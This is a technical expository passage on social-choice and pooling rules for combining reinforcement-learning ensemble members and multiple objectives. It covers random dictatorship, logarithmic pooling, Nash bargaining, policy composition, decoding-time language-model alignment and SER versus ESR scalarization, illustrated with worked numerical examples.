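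Another option is to guarantee strategy-proofness only for voters with certain utilities. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) studies a rule that, with three voters, adopts any alternative that at least two of them rank first and otherwise picks a voter at random. Voters cannot gain by voting dishonestly if their first choice beats their second by at least as much as their second beats their last. No member in the example meets this condition. For member 3, the two gaps are 2 and 4. If the others voted for L and M, an honest vote for R would give member 3 an expected utility of (0 + 4 + 6)/3 = 3.33, while a vote for M would guarantee 4. Lederer concludes that a rule can be both strategy-proof and decisive only if voters strongly favour their first choices.

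This protection is more useful when rival organisations supply the members, since each could otherwise train its own to exaggerate. An engineer who built all the members gains nothing from it, because a trained member with fixed Q-values doesn't misreport anything. Gibbard's guarantee also concerns a single election. Drawing a member once per episode is one election over whole policies, while drawing at every step is many elections whose results affect one another.

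### Whether the lottery maximizes any utility

Let U be any utility function over outcomes, and let U(πᵢ) be its expected value when member i acts alone. If the ensemble draws one member per episode, choosing member i with probability wᵢ, its expected utility is Σᵢ wᵢ U(πᵢ). As with a lottery over actions, the mixture is optimal for U only if every member with positive weight is optimal for U.

Members that share a goal and have learned it perfectly meet this condition. If they make errors, the lottery does only as well as the average member, and following the best member would do better. Members with different goals can usually meet the condition only under a utility function that assigns equal value to their favourite outcomes.

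In the three-member example, random dictatorship chooses L with probability 2/3 and R with probability 1/3. The expected value is 2/3 × 5 ≈ 3.33 for members 1 and 2, and 1/3 × 6 = 2 for member 3. M gives all three members 4, so the lottery is not ex ante Pareto efficient, although neither L nor R is dominated on its own.

The lottery also fails the test of coherence across menus. It is optimal only if L and R have equal utility and M has no more than that. If R is unavailable, member 3 votes for M and the ensemble mixes L with M, which is optimal only if L and M have equal utility. Both choices are therefore optimal only under a utility function that gives all three actions the same utility.

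The Pareto failure is general, because Gibbard's second corollary shows that with at least three alternatives, a strategy-proof rule that always satisfies ex ante Pareto must have a single fixed dictator. To see how random dictatorship fails, suppose the ensemble draws member k with probability α. The other members share a favourite, which k ranks last, and they all rank k's favourite last. With utilities scaled from 0 to 1, the lottery is worth α to k and 1 − α to each of the others. A compromise worth more than α to k and more than 1 − α to the others is better for everyone, but random dictatorship never picks it because it is nobody's first choice. In the example, α is 1/3 for member 3. M is worth 0.67 to member 3, compared with 0.33 from the lottery, and 0.8 to the others, compared with 0.67.

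Having more members doesn't help. Dutta and colleagues describe 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but share the same second choice, and random dictatorship never selects that shared choice. An engineer could keep the lottery as a fallback and replace it with any option that every member expects to be better. That rule would select M, but by Hylland's theorem it can't be strategy-proof.

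Drawing once per episode does better on the planning test. After the draw, the ensemble acts as a single member, so one reward and one discount factor explain its behaviour until the episode ends, even if the members discount differently. In Pitis's work-and-play example, a lottery between the two members results in either playing forever or working forever. Its average summed value is 2, twice what the agent that adds the returns actually gets. However, neither member would carry out the best plan, which is one day of play followed by work.

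### The argument from fair chances

Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 that tossing a coin for an indivisible good seems better than simply giving it to one of two equal claimants. This objection can also support random dictatorship. If an ensemble can serve only one of two members, drawing a member at random gives each a chance, while always choosing member 1 leaves member 2 with none.

Harsanyi replied that the axioms of rational choice apply to social decisions as much as to private ones. If the ensemble is indifferent between serving member 1 and serving member 2, both results of the toss are equally good, so it is hard to see how the toss could be better than either. The conflict extends beyond Diamond's example. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances are inconsistent with the independence axiom.

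The axioms do not forbid the coin toss. An ensemble that adds the two members' utilities with equal weights is indifferent in Diamond's case, so it can toss a coin without lowering the expected total. The dispute begins when a fair toss does lower the total. If serving member 1 is worth 1.1 and serving member 2 is worth 1, the sum always favours member 1. A fair toss lowers the expected total from 1.1 to 1.05, and someone who agrees with Diamond may think fairness is worth that loss.

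An ensemble that strictly prefers a toss to either result will also prefer to toss again once the coin has picked member 1. If it acts on that preference at every step, it draws a member at every step, and in the corridor it reaches a goal only a quarter of the time. To avoid this, it has to remember that member 2 has already had a fair chance. This is reasonable, but it makes the ensemble's preferences depend on its history.

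The argument from fair chances is strongest when no compromise is available. It gives little support to the lottery over L and R in the three-member example, because every member prefers M to that lottery. If the same conflict recurs over many episodes, taking turns also gives each member its share, without relying on luck.

### Drawing a member in order to learn

When the members share a goal and are still learning, the reason to draw one at random is exploration rather than fairness. An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, keeps a probability distribution over what the true values might be, draws one possibility and acts as if it were correct. Applied to whole policies, this is called posterior sampling. An ensemble's members are different guesses that all fit the experience so far, so drawing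 one at random is roughly like drawing from that distribution.

Bootstrapped DQN, introduced by Osband and colleagues, does this with one neural network that branches into several "heads", each with its own Q-values. At the start of each episode, the agent picks a head at random and follows its greedy policy until the episode ends. Keeping the same head throughout helps because some discoveries need a long run of consistent moves, none of which is rewarding or informative by itself.

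Osband and colleagues tested this on chains of different lengths where the best reward was at the far end. They compared Bootstrapped DQN with one variant that drew a new head at every step and another that followed the heads' majority vote. All three used the same network design. Only Bootstrapped DQN, which commits to one head for a whole episode, continued to learn as the chains grew longer. They give a lower bound of 99 + 2^(N − 11) episodes on the expected learning time for a chain of length N when exploration doesn't plan several steps ahead. At N = 30 that is more than 500,000 episodes, and they allowed each method 2,000. The same kind of commitment probably explains why the lottery rule scored higher than averaging, rank voting and majority voting in Chourasia and Singla's grid worlds.

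The agent can explore further along the chain without any head starting with a policy for the whole route, as long as one head overestimates the value of an untried action at the edge of the explored part. Q-learning passes that high estimate back to earlier states, so when the agent draws that head, it goes to the edge and tries the action.

A coherent expected-utility maximizer would explore without choosing at random, by calculating how much each possible experiment is worth for all future episodes and picking the best. Osband and colleagues note that this calculation is intractable even for very simple systems, so drawing a head at random is a substitute that takes less computation. The benefit comes from what the agent learns for later episodes, so it disappears once training ends. At that point Osband and colleagues suggest letting the heads vote, and they found that the vote often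 beat every individual head. The benefit also doesn't extend to members with different goals, since trying out member 3's policy gives members 1 and 2 no reason to want R.

On 49 Atari games, Bootstrapped DQN with ten heads reached human performance about 30% faster on average than an ordinary DQN. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, it found the first key after 20 million frames, while DQN had found no reward after 200 million. Bootstrapped DQN then failed to learn properly from that success. Training each head on its own random part of the data made little difference, so in the main Atari tests all the heads trained on all the data. The heads differed because they started with different weights and each used its own predictions as learning targets.

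Later work has tried to make that variety more reliable. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) analyses a version that adds a fixed random function to each head, which makes it likely that at least one head is optimistic about unexplored states. With K heads, the largest random boost grows roughly in proportion to √(ln K), so going from 10 heads to 100 raises it by only about 40%. The paper also reports that another method, which adds uncertainty only to the last layer of the network, did no better than plain DQN on a hard exploration task because its sampled values stopped being optimistic about unvisited states. It proposes replacing the ensemble with a single network that samples one set of values and keeps it fixed for a whole run. This network explores like an ensemble but needs only about as much computation as an ordinary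 DQN.

Bootstrapped DQN is no longer the strongest explorer on every test. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared it with three methods that give the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. In Qbert and Gravitar, Bootstrapped DQN stopped improving before the others, but this is fairly weak evidence because each agent had only three runs. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses the disagreement between heads to choose which past experiences the agent trains on again.

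## Multiplying policies, logarithmic pooling and Nash bargaining

An ensemble that draws a new member at every step will often play an action that only one member likes. Multiplying the members' action probabilities has the opposite effect, because an action then needs some support from every member. With weights wᵢ that sum to 1, the logarithmic pool is

π(a | s) = ∏ᵢ πᵢ(a | s)^wᵢ / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ_b ∏ᵢ πᵢ(b | s)^wᵢ

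In the three-member example, with Boltzmann policies at τ = 1 and a weight of one third for each member, the two pools are:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members 1 and 2, each | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| Member 3 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Linear pool | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

M is every member's second choice. It is the least likely action in the linear pool and the most likely one in the logarithmic pool.

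### Why multiplying policies adds Q-values

Suppose member i follows a Boltzmann policy with its own temperature τᵢ. The denominator of that policy is the same for every action, so it cancels when the pool is rescaled. What remains is

π(a | s) ∝ ∏ᵢ exp( wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)/τᵢ ) = exp( Σᵢ (wᵢ/τᵢ) Qᵢ(s, a) )

where ∝ means "proportional to". The product of Boltzmann policies is therefore itself a Boltzmann policy, and its Q-value is a weighted sum of the members' Q-values. It ranks the actions exactly as the utilitarian sum does. In the example the averages are 3.33, 4 and 2, and putting them into the Boltzmann formula gives the last row of the table.

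The temperatures act as hidden weights. Halving a member's temperature has the same effect as doubling its Q-values, so if member 3 has a temperature of 0.2 and the others stay at 1, the pool plays R with probability 0.66. Giving a more decisive member more weight may be right when members share a goal and the decisive one has seen more data. When their goals differ, decisiveness may only reflect the units of a member's reward or how much random exploration its designer wanted.

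The plain product, which gives every member an exponent of 1, is a sharper version of the same policy and plays M with probability 0.88. When the members share a goal, the best exponent depends on where their information came from. The geometric average suits information that all members share, and the plain product suits information that each member holds separately, a distinction that *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits to Franz Dietrich and Christian List. If three members start with no preference and learn from separate data, their evidence should add up. If they learned from the same data, the plain product counts it three times, which may be why the geometric average worked best in Wiering and van Hasselt's mazes.

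### Vetoes, closeness and common updates

If one member gives an action a probability of zero, the product is zero, whatever probabilities the others give it. Boltzmann policies with finite Q-values never reach zero but can come close. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which one forecaster assigns an event a probability of 0.001 and another assigns it 0.5. The logarithmic pool gives about 0.03, while the linear pool gives 0.25.

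A veto protects each member from its worst outcomes when members have different goals. If they share a goal, though, a single badly trained member can rule out the best action. Deterministic members can also veto every action between them. If member 1 always plays L and member 3 always plays R, every action has a product of zero and the pool is undefined.

The logarithmic pool is also the policy closest to the members' policies in a particular sense. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions,

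KL(p‖q) = Σ_a p(a) log( p(a)/q(a) )

is zero when they are identical and grows when p puts probability where q has little. *Information from coincidences* (2026) states an identity that holds for any distribution p:

Σᵢ wᵢ KL(p‖πᵢ) = KL(p‖π) − log Z

Only the first term on the right depends on p, and it is zero when p is the pool π. The pool therefore minimizes the weighted divergence, and the minimum, −log Z, measures how much the members disagree. In the example the minimum is 1.09, while the linear pool's weighted divergence is 1.46. Swapping the arguments and minimizing Σᵢ wᵢ KL(πᵢ‖p) gives the linear pool instead. The original divergence heavily penalizes a policy that takes actions some member avoids, while the swapped one heavily penalizes a policy that leaves out actions some member often takes.

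A third property is being externally Bayesian, which means that updating the members on the same evidence before pooling gives the same result as updating the pool afterwards. Bayes' rule multiplies every member's probabilities by the same factor g(a). In the logarithmic pool, these factors combine into g(a) raised to the sum of the weights, so the property holds when the weights sum to 1. Albert Madansky introduced the condition, and Christian Genest used it in 1984 to characterize pooling rules. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) reports the converse, that logarithmic pools are the only externally Bayesian rules under which the pooled value at each outcome depends only on that outcome and the members' probabilities for it.

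The property also matters for policies, even though they are not beliefs. Removing an action from the list is an update with g = 0 for that action. If R becomes unavailable, the logarithmic pool keeps the ratio between L and M and plays them with probabilities 0.34 and 0.66. The linear pool reverses their order. L was more than twice as likely as M, but after each member redistributes its probability for R, the pool plays L with probability 0.493 and M with probability 0.507. This happens because member 3 had put most of its probability on R, and that probability now goes to M.

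The linear pool gives the same probabilities whether the members merge actions before or after pooling. If the ensemble needs only the probability of L against "anything else", the linear pool gives 0.49 either way, while the logarithmic pool gives 0.31 if the members merge M and R after pooling and 0.20 if they merge them first. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a result that no formula can have both this property and external Bayesianity, along with the reply that a group's distribution need not behave like one person's beliefs. For an ensemble, the logarithmic pool is safer when actions may become unavailable, and the linear pool is safer when an engineer may change how actions are grouped.

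### Nash bargaining over expected values

Multiplication also appears in bargaining theory, with a different quantity being multiplied. In 1950 John Nash asked what two bargainers should agree on if failing to agree leaves each with a known fallback. Let vᵢ be member i's expected value from an option and dᵢ its value from the fallback. The Nash solution chooses, among the options that leave no member below its fallback, the one that maximizes the Nash product

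∏ᵢ (vᵢ − dᵢ)

The options include lotteries, for which each vᵢ is an expected value. Nash showed that this is the only rule that is Pareto efficient, treats symmetric bargainers alike, does not depend on the units or zero points of their utilities, and gives the same choice when unchosen options are removed. The formula extends to more members, with exponents if some should have more weight.

With a fallback of 0 for every member, the Nash products in the example are 0 for L, 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 for M and 0 for R, and no lottery has a higher product than M.

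The policy product and the Nash product both favour M, but they choose different actions once member 3's values are multiplied by 10. The Nash product for M rises to 640 and the others stay at zero, so the Nash rule still chooses M. The averages in the logarithmic pool become 3.33, 16 and 20, so the pool plays R with probability 0.98. The rules differ because changing one member's units multiplies every Nash product by the same factor, but changes the exponent on that member's policy in a product of Boltzmann policies.

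The two rules coincide only if a member's utility for an action is the probability it gives that action, and only for choices between single actions. If lotteries are allowed, the Nash solution for those utilities plays L with probability 0.67 and R with probability 0.33, and never plays M. M is a poor compromise because its utility is only 0.27 for members 1 and 2 and 0.12 for member 3.

### The fallback point

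Nash bargaining removes the need to compare the members' units, but someone still has to choose the fallback, and that choice can decide the result:

| Fallback | Value to members 1, 2 and 3 | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 0, 0, 0 | M |
| A uniformly random action | 3, 3, 3.33 | M |
| Random dictatorship | 3.33, 3.33, 2 | M 89%, L 11% |
| Keep playing L | 5, 5, 0 | L |
| Each member's worst action, with D on the list | −30, −30, −1 | R |

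A better fallback gives a member more bargaining power. Members 1 and 2 do better than member 3 under random dictatorship because there are two of them, so the solution moves slightly towards L. If the ensemble already plays L, members 1 and 2 have nothing to gain from bargaining, so no agreement can move it away from L.

The last row uses action D, which changed the result of variance voting. Nobody would choose D, but it lowers the fallbacks of members 1 and 2 so far that losing 4 units reduces their gains by only a small proportion, while member 3's gain rises from 5 to 7 when the ensemble switches from M to R. Setting each fallback at the worst available outcome therefore makes the choice depend on irrelevant actions again. An engineer can avoid this by setting the fallback at what would happen without an agreement, such as switching the ensemble off or giving each member its own share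 of the time. If the members are parts of one program, there may be no such event, and the engineer then has to set the fallback by judging what each member is owed.

Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, groups Nash bargaining with other methods that maximize a geometric average, including Kelly betting, which maximizes the expected logarithm of a gambler's wealth, and Thompson sampling. The post *The Geometric Expectation* describes Nash bargaining in terms of someone who does not know which member of the group they are. This person takes the geometric average of the members' expected utilities, rather than the arithmetic average that Harsanyi's observer takes. An option that gives any member zero expected utility therefore scores zero.

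If each member's utility is rescaled so that its gain at the Nash solution is 1, the Nash solution also has the highest total and the highest minimum. On that scale, the geometric average therefore agrees with both the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. In the example, this rescaling divides every value by 4. The totals are then 2.5 for L, 3 for M and 1.5 for R, and M is the only action that leaves no member at zero. The geometric average thus supplies the exchange rate between members' utilities that utilitarian summation lacks, but the rate can be calculated only after the solution is found, and a new option can change both.

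Diamond's coin toss shows another difference from the sum. The Nash product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the fair toss and zero for giving the good to either member outright, so the rule strictly prefers the toss and violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. In *geometric rationality is not vnm rational*, Garrabrant accepts this and rejects the axioms. *unpacking geometric rationality* objects that an agent knows who it is, which weakens the argument from uncertain identity for a single agent. The objection has less force for an ensemble, which has several members to serve.

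### What goes wrong over several steps

The identity for multiplied policies is exact in a single state, however the Q-values are defined. Over several steps, though, the summed Q-values may not be the correct Q-values for the summed reward.

Boltzmann policies arise naturally in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where an agent receives its reward plus τ times the entropy of its policy at every step. Soft Q-values include future entropy as well as future reward, and the optimal policy is the Boltzmann policy computed from them. The soft value of a state is V(s) = τ log Σ_a exp( Q(s, a)/τ ).

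Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, proved that the average of two members' optimal soft Q-values is never below the optimal soft Q-value for the averaged reward. The average may be too high, and they bound the excess using the Rényi divergence between the two policies, which measures how little the policies overlap. As with the attractors, the excess arises because each member's values are calculated as if that member will control the later steps.

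The size of the error follows from the disagreement measure −log Z. Add an action W to the three-member example that waits for one step, after which the ensemble must choose L, M or R, with γ = 0.9 and τ = 1. The soft value of the next state is 5.32 for members 1 and 2 and 6.13 for member 3. These average 5.59, so the averaged value of waiting is 0.9 × 5.59 = 5.03. An agent trained on the averaged reward would value the next state at 4.50 and waiting at 4.05. The overestimate is 0.98, which is 0.9 × 1.09, the discounted disagreement between the members in the state that follows. Because of it, the pool waits with probability 0.63 instead of 0.39. (Even 0.39 is high because soft values also reward the randomness of the next choice.)

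Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, turned the bound into an exact correction. For two members with weights b and 1 − b, the ensemble should subtract C(s, a) from the weighted Q-values, where

C(s, a) = −γτ E[ log Σ_a′ π₁(a′ | s′)^b π₂(a′ | s′)^(1−b) exp( −C(s′, a′)/τ ) ]

If the episode ends after the next action, C is zero there and the formula reduces to the discounted disagreement. Otherwise it also includes later disagreements. The formula is recursive, like that of a Q-value, so an agent can learn C by similar updates, without seeing the members' rewards.

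Hunt and colleagues tested the correction on tasks designed to expose the error. In one, a location gives a reward of 1 to the first member only, a nearby location gives 1 to the second only, and a third location, in the opposite direction, gives 0.75 to both. With equal weights, the third location is best, with a weighted reward of 0.75 against 0.5 for each of the others. But each member's policy heads for its private reward, so both policies favour the same general direction, and so does their product. The corrected agent went to the shared reward, both in a grid world and with simulated bodies that included a jumping ball and an ant. When the members' policies favoured opposite directions, the product did not settle on either, while the correction again worked. The correction requires training an extra function for each pair of members and every weighting, and Hunt and colleagues warn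 that it becomes much harder to estimate with more than two members.

The product does well when the members' goals are compatible. Haarnoja and colleagues trained one policy to push a cylinder to a given line across a table and another to push it to a line at right angles to the first. The combined policy pushed it to the intersection about as accurately as policies trained for that point. On a real robot arm, they combined a policy for stacking Lego blocks with one for avoiding an obstacle, and tested each policy and the combination ten times. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time and stacked the blocks three times. The avoidance policy never stacked them. The combination avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks every time. The avoidance policy had also earned reward for moving towards the target block, which made agreement easier. These results are good evidence that multiplication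 can combine compatible skills, but they provide little evidence about members in conflict.

Later papers extend the theory to other combined rewards. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives bounds for tasks whose reward is the maximum or minimum of the members' rewards. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) studies when combining value functions is exact. If the combined task differs only in its rewards at final states, the function that combines those rewards must also combine the values everywhere else. Plain averaging fails this requirement in the waiting example.

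### Multiplying language models

Language models give the product an unusually clean application. Developers often train a model to earn a reward while penalizing it for moving away from a reference model. If the penalty is τ times the KL divergence from the reference, the optimal model for reward Rᵢ gives response y to prompt x a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) exp( Rᵢ(y | x)/τ )

The weighted product of several such models, with weights wᵢ that sum to 1, is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp( Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(y | x)/τ ). If all the models share a reference and a penalty strength, this is exactly the model that training on the weighted reward would have produced. A whole response counts as one action, so there are no later steps that could cause an error.

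There are too many possible responses to multiply probabilities over all of them, so Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, apply the product to one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and take the token with the highest weighted product. Users can change the weights without retraining anything. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, the method achieved 12.8% more reward overall than averaging the models' parameters. Retraining on the weighted reward balanced harmlessness and humour better but took more computation.

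Working token by token brings back the multi-step error, because a model's next-token probability reflects how well that model would continue the text, not how the ensemble will. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this error using the small model GPT-2 and two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". The token-level product gave too much probability to "a great guy", which starts with words that suit both prompts, and too little to "Carl Sagan". Over 200 completions, the probabilities under a prompt that asked for a physicist and author had a correlation of 0.958 with the product of whole-text probabilities and 0.090 with the token-level product.

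Their remedy is to generate several texts in parallel, compare each partial text's weight under the whole-text product with its weight under the sampling procedure, and replace the less promising ones with copies of the more promising ones. As the number of texts grows, the samples approach the true product. On tasks such as database queries and school mathematics, combining two prompts or two models this way usually beat the better of the two alone, though not on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Sampling from the averaged probabilities cannot beat the better member, because a random draw from a linear pool is right exactly as often as the average member. An ensemble that instead takes the most probable answer in the linear pool can beat all its members, for the same reason that a majority vote can.

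Other methods change what the ensemble multiplies or how much computation it needs. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) pools a trained model with its reference model. This imitates a different penalty strength without retraining, but doubles decoding time and memory. *Merge and Guide* (2025) guides a language model with one value model, made by blending the parameters of several. This avoids running each value model separately, but it assumes that blending parameters approximates blending predictions.

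### Whether members gain by joining a pool

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, use the logarithmic pool to ask when several agents benefit from merging into one. They represent an agent as a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes and take log Pᵢ(o) as its utility for outcome o, because training usually rewards neural networks for the log-probability they give to the data. Applying the Boltzmann formula at τ = 1 to a weighted sum of these utilities produces the logarithmic pool. Agent i gains from joining pool P if its expected utility is higher when outcomes are drawn from P than when they are drawn from Pᵢ.

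With two possible outcomes, the agents can't all gain. If agent i gives the first outcome probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the agent's gain is

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) log( xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ) )

and the pool always lies between two agents that disagree. Take agents at 0.6 and 0.9 with equal weights, which gives a pool at 0.79. The first agent gains 0.08 and the second loses 0.25. If the agents are on opposite sides of one half, both lose.

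With three or more outcomes, all of them can gain. Lee and colleagues construct agents that mostly expect one shared outcome, give a small probability to a private one and almost rule out everyone else's. For two agents, one case is:

| | Shared | Private to 1 | Private to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| Agent 2 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

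Each agent nearly vetoes the other's private outcome, the pool concentrates on the shared one, and each agent gains 0.13.

A linear pool can never benefit everyone in this sense. Lee and colleagues explain this by its equivalence to random dictatorship, under which an agent suffers when a hostile one is drawn. Their proof relies on something more specific, an identity for the gain:

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

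where H is entropy. The last term can't raise the gain, since a KL divergence is never negative. An agent therefore gains only if the pool has lower entropy than the agent itself. Averaging different distributions always produces more entropy than the agents have on average, so at least one of them must lose.

The identity suggests that "gain" partly rewards concentration. Agent 1 can also become more concentrated without a partner, by raising its probabilities to a power and rescaling them. When its entropy matches the pool's, it has gained 0.17, more than the 0.13 it gained by joining. Among all distributions with a given entropy, a sharpened or flattened copy of Pᵢ has the highest expected log Pᵢ, so an agent can always do at least as well by adjusting its own temperature as by joining a pool with the same entropy.

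An agent with utility log Pᵢ would always pick its most probable outcome rather than sample from Pᵢ. Sampling from Pᵢ is optimal only if entropy also has value, as in the objective behind the Boltzmann policy. Adding entropy to the utility turns an agent's score under P into −KL(P‖Pᵢ), which is highest when P equals Pᵢ. No agent can then gain from any pool, and the logarithmic pool has the smallest weighted loss. The theorems of Lee and colleagues are correct for the utility they chose, but the unanimous gains do not show that cooperation achieved anything the agents could not have achieved alone.

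Their baseline is also demanding, since it gives each agent sole control, which members with different goals can't all have. In the three-member example, every member does worse under the logarithmic pool than it would alone. But every member does better under the pool than if one of the Boltzmann policies were drawn at random. The expected value rises from 3.30 to 3.98 for members 1 and 2, and from 2.65 to 2.92 for member 3. Nash bargaining compares outcomes with a fallback in this way, and the comparison needs no entropy term.

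Other results in the paper hold however one measures gain. Any distribution without zeros is the logarithmic pool of any chosen number of distinct agents, so one can't tell which members an ensemble has from its behaviour alone. Lee and colleagues also apply the pool to the "Waluigi effect", a reported tendency for training a good trait into a language model to make the opposite trait easier to draw out. They prove that if the weight of a benevolent component rises while overall behaviour barely changes, and no other aligned component loses weight, then an opposed component must gain weight. This is because the pool adds log-probabilities, so something has to cancel the increase. The result depends heavily on the condition that behaviour barely changes, and developers who train in a good trait usually want behaviour to change. Lee and colleagues also caution that the components need not correspond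 to identifiable parts of a real network.

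## Linear and nonlinear weighting of several objectives

The rules so far combine members that are already trained. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an engineer who has access to the rewards can combine those instead and train one policy on the result. The objectives take the place of members. Each step yields a vector of rewards, with one number per objective, and a scalarization turns the vector of returns into the single number that training maximizes. Because one policy chooses every action, values are no longer estimated for policies that won't be in control, but the engineer still has to decide how to trade one objective against another.

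### Scoring expected or realized returns

Let G = (G₁, …, Gₙ) be the returns on n objectives in one episode, and let J = E[G] be their averages under a policy. There are three common ways to score the policy:

- Linear scalarization: w₁J₁ + … + wₙJₙ
- Scalarized expected returns (SER): u(E[G])
- Expected scalarized returns (ESR): E[u(G)]

The function u may be nonlinear, such as a product. SER applies u to the average returns, while ESR applies u to each episode's returns and then averages the results. If u is a weighted sum, the order of these steps makes no difference, and both criteria reduce to the linear rule. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that linear scalarization is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward Σ wᵢRᵢ, so any standard algorithm can handle it.

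According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), SER is the more common criterion in multi-objective reinforcement learning and ESR in game theory. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) match the two criteria to different situations. SER suits a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about its average power use and delay, while ESR suits a patient who will undergo a treatment only once and cares about that single outcome.

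Suppose an agent has three deterministic policies, whose returns on two objectives are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) in every episode. It can also toss a fair coin before each episode and follow one of the two extreme policies to the end. With equal weights for the sum, and the product as u, the scores are:

| Policy | Expected returns | Sum | Product under SER | Product under ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
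| First extreme | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise | (4, 4) | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Second extreme | (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between the extremes | (5, 5) | 10 | 25 | 0 |

### Why no weights select the compromise

If the first objective has a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w, the three deterministic policies, with returns of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), score 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). At least one of the two extreme policies always scores 5 or more, so (4, 4) never has the highest score, even though neither extreme is better for both objectives.

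The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, which on a plane is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A weighted sum picks the point furthest in some direction, and that point is always on the edge of the hull. Here (4, 4) lies in a dent, below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), so no weighted sum with positive weights picks it. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) use such dents in *Scalar reward is not enough* to argue against reducing several objectives to one reward.

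Randomized policies remove the dent. The coin toss gives each objective an expected return of 5, compared with 4 under (4, 4). Randomization removes such dents in any environment with finitely many states and actions. Returns are linear over the polytope of occupancy measures that Alamdari and colleagues use, so the return vectors that randomized policies can achieve also form a convex polytope. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that every Pareto-optimal policy then maximizes some weighted sum with positive weights. The argument from dents therefore matters only if the agent is not allowed to randomize, or if a good average can't make up for a bad episode.

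An option can maximize a weighted sum but tie with others, so the sum alone does not select it. Equal weights give the outcomes (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10) the same score, and any other weights favour one of the extremes. The agent needs a nonlinear rule to strictly prefer (5, 5) to both extremes.

Engineers who don't know the weights often look for a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every choice of linear weights. In the example, the two extremes are enough. A Pareto coverage set must reach every Pareto-optimal return vector, including all the mixtures. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) trains one policy that takes the desired trade-off as an input, which avoids storing many policies.

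### Independence, Pareto and equality

The linear sum satisfies independence and ex ante Pareto, but it does not account for inequality. It gives the coin toss the same score as either extreme, and it scores a guaranteed (5, 5) no higher than a guaranteed (10, 0).

Under SER, the product strictly favours the coin toss but violates independence. It ranks (4, 4) above (10, 0), by 16 to 0. If the agent mixes each of them half and half with (0, 10), the expected returns become (2, 7) and (5, 5). Their products are 14 and 25, so the ranking reverses.

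Under ESR, the product is the expectation of a fixed utility function over outcomes, so it satisfies independence. The coin toss scores 0, because one objective has a return of 0 in every episode, and (4, 4) ranks higher. But the toss has an expected return of 5 on each objective, compared with 4 for (4, 4), so this ranking violates ex ante Pareto.

Harsanyi's theorem explains why changing u can't remove the conflict. With objectives in place of members, its premises allow only a weighted sum w₁J₁ + w₂J₂. Egalitarians usually also want the score to satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving some return from the better-off objective to the worse-off one should raise the score, provided that the two don't simply swap positions. Moving one unit from objective 1 to objective 2 changes the weighted sum by w₂ − w₁, and the reverse move changes it by w₁ − w₂. These can't both be positive,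 so no weighted sum satisfies the principle. SER gives up Harsanyi's premise that the group satisfies the axioms, while ESR gives up the Pareto premise.

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) choose ESR in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* because SER can count a policy as fair even if it is unfair in every episode. This reason is stronger for a single episode than for many, as is the egalitarian objection to ex ante Pareto. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) illustrates the same distinction with a policy that earns more on both objectives on average, but whose returns on the two objectives have a product of zero in every episode.

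ESR also makes the exact form of u important. The product, its square root and its logarithm all rank policies identically under SER, but can rank them differently under ESR. For example, a coin toss between (1, 1) and (9, 9) and a certain (6, 6) both always give the two objectives equal values. The expected product is 41 for the toss and 36 for the certain option, so maximizing it selects the toss, even though each objective's expected value is only 5 under the toss. The expected geometric mean is 5 for the toss and 6 for the certain option, so maximizing it selects the certain option. An engineer who uses ESR to promote equality should therefore also check what u implies about risk.

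### What the nonlinear criteria cost over several steps

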